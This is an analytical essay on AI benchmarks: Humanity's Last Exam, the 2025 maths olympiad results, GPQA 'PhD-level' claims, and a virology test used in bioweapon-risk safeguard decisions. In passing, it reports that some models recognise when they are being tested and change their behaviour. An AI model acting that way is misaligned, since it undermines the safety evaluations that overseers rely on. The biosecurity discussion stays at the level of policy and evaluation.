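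Removing the questions that a model answers correctly can greatly distort a comparison with people. Suppose a model and a panel of experts each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and neither is more likely to miss the questions that the other missed. If an organiser removes every question the model got right, the model scores zero on the remaining 200 and the experts score 80%. The selection produces this 80-point gap even though they scored equally on the full set. If the organiser instead removed the questions the experts got right, the experts would score zero and the model 80%.

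The actual scores were a little above zero, partly because models guess and don't give the same answer every time. A question that a model gets right one time in ten has a 90% chance of staying in the exam after a single check, and the model may then get it right when it takes the exam. A program that guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank would average up to 4.8% (a fifth of the 24% of questions that are multiple-choice). At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, all lower than that program might have scored.

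The Nature paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, but it still presents the scores as showing a marked gap between the models and human experts. The gap probably was large in early 2025. DeepSeek R1, which played no part in choosing the questions, scored only 8.5% on those without images, so the questions weren't hard only for the models used to screen them. But the scores can't show how large the gap was.

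Experts trying to write questions that would defeat the models failed in about 57,000 attempts, or roughly four out of five. No single model would have scored 80% on all the attempts, because one right answer from any model was usually enough to reject a question, and writers could revise a question and try again. Even so, anyone comparing models with experts at the end of 2024 needed to know about the rejected questions as well as the accepted ones.

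### Wrong answers in the key

Keeping only the questions that models fail also lets through questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. Then 190 of those 950 remain, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, and the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

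Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full. In July 2025, Michael Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have only ever made a few atoms of it and do not expect it to behave like a noble gas.

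The exam's organisers responded in the Nature paper with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. When several experts reviewed each question and its author could reply, they disputed about 18% of the answers. Counting every answer that at least one reviewer disputed raised the figure to 25%, which the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's result. They add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work, which an outsider may not find in the literature, and that the correct answer to some multiple-choice questions is the most plausible of the options given. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an essential fact or a decades-old paper that the others had missed.

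This explains the difference between the two estimates fairly well, but 18% is still nearly one answer in five. The point about laboratory experience is also only a partial defence, since nobody else can easily check an answer that depends on it. For the exam as a whole, the organisers had students from leading US universities work through a sample of 200 questions and found a disagreement rate of 15.4%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

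Other benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of programming, are broken. OpenAI uses benchmark results in its safety decisions and warns that flawed tests can mislead people about what a model can do. Faulty questions usually make a model look weaker than it is.

### What "human level" would mean

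No single person could pass Humanity's Last Exam. A mathematician who answered every mathematics question correctly and left the rest blank would score 41%, and no mathematician could answer them all, because they come from specialties that each take years to learn. Most adults would score close to zero apart from lucky guesses.

"Human level" could instead mean the score of a committee with a specialist for every question. A committee of the people who wrote the questions would score 100% by definition. The organisers' audit, in which experts disputed 15.4% of the answers, suggests that a committee of other specialists would score at most about 85%. Even that is generous, because the auditors settled disagreements by discussing them with the question writers, which exam candidates can't do.

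The Nature paper does not report a score for human test-takers, and without real human scores the exam is not, strictly speaking, human-normed. Even so, *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in AI, puts the experts' average above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. Voss (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, a news site article from November 2026, that human experts still beat the best AI by more than 40 points.

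The conditions also differ from those in which a scholar would work. The official leaderboard does not let models search the web or use other tools, while someone translating Palmyrene would have a dictionary and a library. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* ranks systems that do have tools, and blames their exclusion elsewhere for widespread confusion about what the top score is. (Zoom, the video-call company, has its own AI systems to promote.)

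### Scores and headlines

When the exam launched, o1 scored 8.0%, the highest of any model that could take the whole exam. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 25.3%. When Nature published the exam paper in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026), which follows a betting market on the exam, gave top scores of 44.7% and 46.4% in May. In late November, the best score on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 54.8%.

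On 30 January 2026, two days after the Nature paper appeared online, the University of Sydney republished an essay from The Conversation by two of its academics, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, as *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). The exam has no pass mark, so no score on it can be a fail. The leading model's score had also nearly quintupled in a year and was close to what a mathematician would get by answering every mathematics question correctly.

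The article below the headline explained most of this. Riemer and Peter gave the 38.3% figure, explained that the organisers had rejected any question AI could answer, and wrote that the low scores "were the point". They argued that rising scores do not mean that models are approaching human intelligence, because developers train models to do well on benchmarks. They concluded that any discussion of superintelligence "remains science fiction". But if they are right about rising scores, the exam also can't show that AI is far from human intelligence.

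It is reasonable to suspect that models have trained on the exam's questions, which have been public since early 2025. The organisers kept a private set of questions to detect this, but Scale Labs does not report scores on it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in scores comes from exposure to the public questions. Exposure is very unlikely to explain the whole rise, because models have also done work that memorised exam answers would not have helped with. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

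Reports continued to grade AI like a school student as its scores rose. In June, when the best models were getting nearly half the questions right, *AI has passed the test but not the exam* (Sandle, 2026) again described the results in terms of pass and fail. The same month, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), in Scientific American, covered a different test of ten research-level mathematics problems, of which the best model had solved six or seven. That score is a C– only by the standards of a classroom test, where the teacher has already taught the class how to do the questions.

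The coverage could have given more attention to the models' overconfidence. Models taking the exam also state their confidence in each answer, and a well-calibrated model is right about half the time when it states 50% confidence. Most of the models in the Nature paper had calibration errors above 70%, because they were nearly certain of wrong answers. This matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot, and measuring it does not require a comparison with people. Calibration has improved along with accuracy. In November 2026, the top model's calibration error was 39% and the runner-up's was 20%.

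### The name

According to the Wikipedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, came up with the idea for the exam after a conversation with Elon Musk. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in January 2025 that the organisers dropped the original name, "Humanity's Last Stand", as too dramatic. It isn't clear who chose the final name.

Phan and colleagues called the exam "last" because they meant it to be the final academic benchmark with fixed answers and a broad range of subjects. They expected AI to need many other kinds of test afterwards. Someone who has only seen the name could easily take it to mean the last exam people will set before machines overtake them, or a final hurdle between AI and humanity. Either way, they would take a low score to mean that people are still safely ahead.

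The Nature paper has a plainer title and, after explaining the original name, refers to the exam only as HLE. It no longer describes the exam as "final". One contributor, writing in *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature* on Economist Writing Every Day, called the new title "more generic". Scale Labs still uses the old name and describes the exam on its website as the last of its kind.

Objections have tended to concern what the exam's name implies. Riemer and Peter quote Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who said that no static test captures the essence of humanity. He sees that essence in people's ability to evolve and take on questions nobody had imagined.

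Researchers at Google DeepMind responded to the name with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But the prompts come in groups of four similar versions, and the five models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts at a whole group. The same generation of models could answer about half of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set that almost nobody can answer, but still made occasional mistakes on these easy prompts. A hard exam does not reveal this kind of unreliability because it measures the most difficult things a model can do.

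### False reassurance

The headline of Roose's story, "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out", suggests that the time to worry is when AI passes, so a reader who hears a year later that AI is failing might well conclude that there is no hurry.

A model could score 5% on Humanity's Last Exam and still have a dangerous capability, because the exam deliberately excludes questions about weapons of mass destruction and, like other exams, does not measure autonomy. The organisers wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* still linked a high score to the first signs of artificial general intelligence.

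A low score does not rule out research ability either. In one month of 2026, Anthropic's models were solving open problems in physics while the best official score on the exam was below 55%, so anyone waiting for AI to pass before taking its research ability seriously would have waited too long.

It is not known how much the reports of failure reassured anyone. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with school mathematics, people lowered their expectations of ChatGPT less after it failed a hard question than after it failed an easy one. This suggests that readers who know the exam covers hummingbird anatomy and Palmyrene would take little comfort from a low score, and might even find 38% alarming. But those who see only the words "AI", "failing" and "exam" may picture an ordinary exam and feel much more reassured. No experiment seems to have compared these two groups of readers.

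There also seems to be no public evidence that the scores reassured policymakers. One of the organisers' aims was to inform them, and the Nature paper describes the exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers, but it gives no example of an official using it. Riemer and Peter's advice was for people choosing AI tools for work. The case for a harmful effect on policy is therefore weaker than the case that the headlines were misleading. Supporting it would take evidence such as a minister or legislator citing the low scores as a reason to wait.

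Any comfort people may have drawn from the scores was soon out of date, though the exam has lasted longer than its makers expected. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but on the official leaderboard none did until after May 2026. The exam isn't saturated yet, even if the realistic maximum is about 85%. In November, the top model led the next by more than eight points, while the models in second to sixth place were within one another's margins of error.

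Evaluators have nonetheless started to move from the original exam to revised versions. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the AI-ranking company Artificial Analysis, listed the full exam among its "legacy" tests. The company's main index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version. The Center for AI Safety also has a revised version, HLE-Rolling, which it updates as people report errors. For the September 2026 release, the organisers also replaced some of the easier questions with harder ones from the private set. Correcting the answers should raise models' scores, but harder questions will lower them. A reporter who misses the change could mistake a lower score on the new version for a decline in AI's abilities.

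## Olympiad medals and "PhD-level" claims in government briefings

Two government briefings gave officials other exam results. The UK government prepared *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023, for the following month's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. World leaders at the summit called for a shared scientific assessment of AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also helped review the UK paper. Neither document sets out government policy, so any effect on laws would have come through what readers learned about AI's abilities.

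### The UK paper

The UK paper lists 12 things that leading models could do "with varying degrees of success and reliability", including scoring highly on high-school and undergraduate exams, for which it cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The main text leaves out the bar exam and its disputed percentile. A timeline lists above-median scores for GPT-4 on the LSAT and parts of the SAT and GRE, and the text puts it at about the level of the median human on calculus questions. This account of GPT-4's results was much more modest than the newspaper coverage in March.

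The paper also reported that AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take a series of actions towards a goal, "currently struggle to perform most tasks". They got stuck in loops, could not correct themselves or failed at crucial steps. The evidence included the experiments by Kinniment and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents completed only the easiest tasks. News coverage of GPT-4 had mostly omitted that line of research, but the summit's briefing included it.

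The paper also warned against the opposite error of treating a low score as proof that a model can't do something. Users often discover abilities that a developer's tests missed, and better prompts, tools or supporting software can cheaply improve a model after its training is finished.

The paper bases none of its main judgments about dangerous capabilities on an exam. It describes the uplift to cyberattackers as limited, because models often made things up or gave unhelpful answers. For biological weapons, it leaves open whether models offered any advantage over a web search, since studies had not made that comparison.

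The introduction is less balanced. It mentions high exam scores but not the agents' failures, so a minister who read only the introduction would not have learned how badly AI did when acting on its own.

### Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Exam results were more prominent in the new report, published in February 2026. Its list of key developments opens with mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, and the first example is AI's gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The introduction adds that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer "PhD-level science questions as well as subject-matter experts".

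The olympiad is a contest for students who have not yet started university. They work on six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. Unreleased systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored exactly 35 by solving the same five problems. Scientific American reported that 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

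Olympiad coordinators officially graded Google's answers by the same criteria as the students', according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI's result had no official marks. The company asked three former medallists to grade each proof independently and then agree on a score, according to its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

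The organisers confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but their review did not cover the model or how Google had run it. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether any humans were involved. Google disclosed that it had trained the model further on mathematical problem-solving, given it a collection of good solutions and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

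Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, also objected in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that models often produce several solutions and then pick the best one. This is like letting a group of students work separately and submit only their strongest answer. Her objection is a good reason not to rank the systems against individual teenagers, but it matters less for judging what AI can do, because discarding failed attempts doesn't make the final proof any less correct.

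The same 35-point score drew opposite reactions. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called it a "moon landing moment", while Popular Science ran the headline *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Twenty-six teenagers did outscore the AI systems, which matched or beat the other 96% of contestants.

A better reason for doubt is that the solved problems were unusually easy. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Google's systems had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad and one rated 30 from a US competition in 2025, so the five solutions showed no new ability.

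An olympiad usually has two hard problems. A system that solves every easy and medium problem but neither hard one would score 28 points, which earned a silver medal in 2024. The 2025 gold medal may therefore reflect that year's problems as much as any improvement in the systems.

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished results that might generate hype from those that would be informative, so Epoch AI's low opinion of the medal was not just a reaction to the publicity. It did see one real advance, in reliability. Each system had a single chance to submit and produced five proofs without a logical gap. The proofs were also written in ordinary language, which software cannot check automatically as it can a final number.

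### What "PhD-level" refers to

The science claim rests largely on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which experts average 65%. The experts had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Excluding questions they later identified as flawed raises their score to 74%. Skilled people from other fields could search the web and spent more than half an hour on average, but they got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

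AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both of the experts who checked it got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Those experts would score 100% on Diamond by definition, so a fair comparison needs new experts.

When OpenAI tested its model o1 in September 2024, it recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions. They scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a Nature news report that Human Progress reposted as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The often-quoted expert score of 65% comes from the full GPQA set, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives it as the score for the 198 Diamond questions.

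The average also hides large differences between subjects. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, on a single attempt, scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. It does not give the experts' scores by subject. If the chemists did about as well as the experts overall, they beat o1 in chemistry, and o1's overall lead came from physics.

In another respect the comparison understates the model's ability, because each expert answered questions in one field and o1 answered questions in all three. A physicist who got 65% in physics and 34% in the other two subjects would average about 44% on a test with equal shares of each. Someone with one PhD could not be expected to match o1 across all three subjects.

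OpenAI said o1 was better than someone with a PhD at some of the problems such a person should be able to solve, and warned readers not to conclude that it was generally more capable. A few months earlier, at Dartmouth College in June 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had similarly limited her forecast to "PhD intelligence for specific tasks".

That limit was gone by the time GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and said that using GPT-5 was like talking to a "PhD-level expert" in any area. His comparison replaced a score on a set of questions with a description of a person. A listener could reasonably imagine someone who can run a research project for several years, since a PhD certifies that ability, but GPQA does not test it.

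The evidence OpenAI published that day was more modest. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that the model was comparable to or better than experts in about half of cases, on tasks from more than 40 occupations. This is an impressive result, and it is better evidence of ability at work than a multiple-choice score, but it does not show that the model is an expert in everything.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced a two-part benchmark that directly compared exam-style questions with research tasks. Olympiad medallists and coaches wrote the 100 short-answer questions, and scientists wrote the 60 research tasks. Each research task had a 10-point marking scheme, and a solution needed seven points to count as correct.

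GPT-5.2 got 92% on GPQA, 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks. The size of the last drop is uncertain because the question writers had discarded some tasks that OpenAI's models could solve, another model graded the answers, and OpenAI gives no score for human scientists. Even so, GPT-5.2 scored far above the experts on GPQA but failed three-quarters of the tasks that most resembled a scientist's work. Those tasks were still neater than real research, because they were self-contained and did not require the model to come up with a new hypothesis or run an experiment.

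GPQA is no longer very informative about the leading models. GPT-6 Astra has scored 96.3% on the Diamond questions, according to Artificial Analysis, and the testing company Vals AI has stopped running *GPQA Diamond* on new models because the benchmark is saturated. Any claim that a 2026 model is "PhD-level" needs other evidence.

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) offers policymakers accounts of how scientists use ChatGPT, along with policy suggestions for supporting AI progress in science and mathematics. These accounts are closer to research than a multiple-choice test is, but a company that selects its own examples has an incentive to choose favorable ones.

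### From the report to the press release

The international report's chapter on capabilities gives a much fuller picture than the report's opening claims. It explains that the olympiad systems solved five of six problems "under competition-like conditions", and that one of the systems was an unreleased experimental model. It also describes the failures that the word "jagged" refers to. A pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's task, and adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem could make models much less accurate. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

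Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and practical use an "evaluation gap" and treat it as a central challenge. One study they cite found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks with AI help, although they believed it was speeding them up.

The office of the report's chair announced the report on 3 February in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). The table compares the announcement with the report's list of key developments and its chapter on capabilities.

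| | Chapter on capabilities | Key developments | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Five of six problems | Gold-medal performance | Gold-medal performance |
| Science questions | Over 80% on GPQA, with leading models above PhD-level experts on the Diamond set | Not mentioned | Above PhD-level experts on "science benchmarks" |
| Coding tasks | 25 minutes at 80% success, or just over two hours at 50% | About half an hour, done "reliably" | "Multiple hours", with no success rate |
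| Uneven performance | Many examples | "Jagged" | "Jagged" |
| Evaluation gap | A central challenge | Safety tests harder to run reliably | Some models can recognise tests |

The biggest change is in the coding result. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The half-hour and two-hour figures describe the same systems at different success rates. Such a system would complete about eight out of ten tasks that take people 25 minutes each, and about five out of ten that take just over two hours.

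"Multiple hours" is defensible because the press release claims only that AI can complete "some" tasks of that length. But the release leaves out that the system fails about half the time on such tasks, and its figure is about four times as long as the one in the report's own summary. This matters for judging risk because, of these results, the coding figure comes closest to measuring autonomy.

The press release also compares AI with humans in cybersecurity, saying that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major competition. The report's executive summary makes no such comparison and says that an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. Neither figure shows how much damage an agent could do to a defended network.

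The press release kept some important caveats. The word "jagged" appears in the same paragraph as the gold medal. The release also reported that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, a serious problem for safety testing that an exam score would not reveal. Its warning about biological weapons is based on tests in which companies could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, rather than on GPQA. The press release exaggerated less than much of the coverage of GPT-4's bar exam, but it made AI look better at working alone than the report's summary did.

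### Did the olympiad predict research mathematics?

In 2025, several mathematicians and commentators argued that the olympiad result meant little for research. Riehl pointed out that a research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had an olympiad gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as a student but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". When Riehl asked chatbots questions from her own field, their arguments tended to be right on standard topics but subtly wrong on current research.

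Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. The newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called this "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

In 2026, within about a year and a half of the olympiad medals, AI systems proved major open results in mathematics, the kind of work that the sceptics had contrasted with olympiad problems. Whether Schmidt was right depends on the exact deadline and on what counts as a world-class mathematician, since the best mathematicians also build theories and decide which problems are worth solving. But his forecast was much closer to the truth than calling it a "fantasy" suggested.

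Buzzard's comparison was accurate about the summer of 2025 but a poor guide to the next year. A student with a gold medal needs many years of study to reach the frontier of research, but an AI system does not have to develop the way a person does. Expecting it to take as long projected human development onto AI and, in this case, underrated it.

Riehl had also said that she would trust an AI's proof only if a computer could check it, and that the technology was not quite ready. Anthropic's models have since put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

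The international report had a similar timing problem. It used evidence published before December 2025, and according to one of its tables, most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematics and science problems requiring "novel insight". An official who consulted the report at the end of 2026 would have found a badly outdated account of AI's mathematical ability, even though the report was less than a year old.

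Epoch AI's argument holds up better because it concerned what the medal added to existing evidence. The longer trend was more informative than the medal alone. In 2024, Google's specialised systems needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and two to three days of computing to reach the silver standard. A year later, its new system read the problems in English and finished within the students' time limit. The medal was a fair early sign if people read it as part of that trend, but it was not evidence that the systems of July 2025 could do research.

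One correct forecast doesn't show that exams are a reliable early sign in general. AI systems reached passing scores on medical licensing questions in 2022, but the 2024 models in the Oxford trial gave members of the public no measurable benefit. Mathematics has two advantages over medicine here. A mathematician's finished product is a written argument, so the AI does not have to examine a patient or run an experiment. Developers can also train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers, which Bengio and colleagues describe as useful for mathematics and computer code.

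It is less clear how much of this progress carries over to fields where answers are harder to check. OpenAI said its olympiad system relied on general-purpose training rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology", which would be a reason to expect gains elsewhere. Google's system had extra mathematical training, and the international report describes both systems as specialised for mathematics. It adds that most evidence about these reasoning methods came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about whether the gains would extend to other fields.

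Anthropic's models solved open problems in black-hole physics in 2026, so the progress was not confined to pure mathematics, though theoretical physics is closely related to it. In laboratory science, GPT-5.2 scored 25% on research tasks a year ago, and current models would probably do much better. The tasks do not include the experiments themselves, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could carry them out.

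Finding software flaws is more like mathematics than making a biological weapon is, because an attacker can quickly test whether an attack works and try again. Making a biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory work, so AI progress in mathematics is a much weaker guide to that risk.

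## A virology exam used to judge biological risk

The Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in April 2025, covers knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed it with colleagues from the Center for AI Safety, MIT and the Brazilian university UFABC. By contrast, nobody designed the bar exam or the mathematics olympiad to measure danger, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam banned questions about weapons of mass destruction.

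The researchers consulted virologists to write the questions, which numbered 322 at launch, according to eWeek. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that virologists with PhD-level training averaged 22.1% on questions in their own declared specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model, got 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.6%. METR (2026) notes that o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions matched to each expert's specialty.

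This percentile is much easier to defend than GPT-4's on the bar exam, because the comparison group was specialists working in their own fields and the conditions were reasonable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

The experts' low average partly reflects the marking. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a test-taker has to identify all the correct ones. Suppose a question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one separately. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get all five right 22% of the time, and someone who judges 85% correctly will do so 44% of the time. A model can therefore double the experts' score with a fairly modest advantage on each statement, so "twice as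 good as a virologist" would be a poor description of the result. The strict marking is still defensible, since one bad decision can ruin an experiment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, also reported in 2025 that models had overtaken people with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work. But in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex still scored below experts on ProtocolQA, which also covers laboratory troubleshooting.

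### Closer to the risk than a textbook exam

Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the virology test, told Chow that lack of access to expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. A model that can work out why an experiment failed supplies some of that expertise, which textbooks often leave out.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people find hard to write down or teach. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds: expert judgment that people could write down but usually haven't, physical skill that comes from practice, and knowledge held by a team whose members each know part of the work. The virology test covers expert judgment but can't cover physical skill, because test-takers don't handle any equipment.

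Jia and her co-authors, writing for SecureBio, think the need for manual skill protects the public less than people assume. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. If they are right, the exam tests the knowledge that is harder to acquire.

The exam still doesn't cover everything an attacker would need, including materials and equipment, the persistence to continue through repeated failures, and the intent to cause harm. Experts also wrote the questions, and they know which details matter and what to call them. A novice may not, much as participants in the Oxford medical trial left out symptoms that the chatbot needed.

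### How the result travelled

Chow's headline put the models "in the Lab", and eWeek wrote that AI had beaten virologists at laboratory tasks, although the models had done no laboratory work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that recorded the story as a credible risk of harm in *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). The OECD does not present the monitor's entries as its official views.

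Governments received the result in an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which described models as outperforming 94% of tested experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Bengio and colleagues repeated the figure in the 2026 edition and immediately added that its effect on real-world risk was highly uncertain. Policymakers who read the passage saw the caveat with the percentile, unlike most people who read about GPT-4's bar exam result.

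The companies had seen the results months before the public. In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI acknowledged the research in a risk framework and wrote that it would "potentially utilize" safeguards on virology questions. OpenAI told Chow that it had added protections against biological misuse to o3 and o4-mini. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University wanted the law to require testing before release. The exam became part of the argument for safeguards, but OpenAI's statement does not show that the exam prompted its protections.

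### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

The best-documented decision of this kind came a month later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Programs called classifiers check what users ask and what the model writes, and block a narrow range of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls make the model harder to steal. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the older standard.

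Anthropic's policy requires the stricter protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not established that the model is well below it. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections. It applied them as a precaution and said it might loosen them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The company had begun preparing earlier because it expected one of its next models to come close to the threshold (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

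The evidence included Anthropic's own trials, in which novices worked on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues write that these trials found notable uplift and contributed to the decision. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic had published its models' results on the virology test but didn't mention the test in its announcement, so the test was probably one of several pieces of evidence.

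The first public account of the decision was a TIME article that was published early and then briefly taken offline. According to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the article revealed that evaluators had found the model "may be able to assist novices" in building biological weapons. Anthropic's position was that it could not show the model was safe enough for the old standard, which is a weaker claim than saying the model was dangerous.

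### What "could not rule it out" means

OpenAI and Google made similar decisions in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI activated its "High capability" safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as a "precautionary approach", while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Google model to trigger the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

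Exams are much better at ruling out a danger than at showing that it exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could give novices dangerous help, and that 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones outscore experts on an exam. If the model scores below the experts, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. If it outscores them, the chance rises only to about 17%, because many harmless models also outscore the experts.

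The exam becomes less useful as models improve. If 90% of harmless models also beat the experts, beating them leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at about 10.5%, almost the same as before the exam. METR makes the same point without numbers. Companies could once cite scores below the expert level as a reason to think their models were safe. They lost this easy argument when the models overtook the experts, although the higher scores don't establish that the models are dangerous.

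No company can ever prove a model harmless, so a standard of "could not rule it out" might apply to every future model whatever the real risk. This is a good reason to use the standard only for measures that impose a fairly small burden and are easy to reverse. Anthropic's classifiers require moderately more computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, but the company can tighten or loosen them. The standard would be much harder to defend as grounds for permanently banning a type of research. It also needs some test that a model could pass, or the safeguards could never be relaxed.

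### Testing novices in a laboratory

A randomised trial of uplift can provide such a test. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the largest so far in a real biology laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). A consortium of AI companies was one of the trial's two funders but had no authority over the design.

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models' safety classifiers were off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

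Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find out for themselves which methods and supplies to use. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

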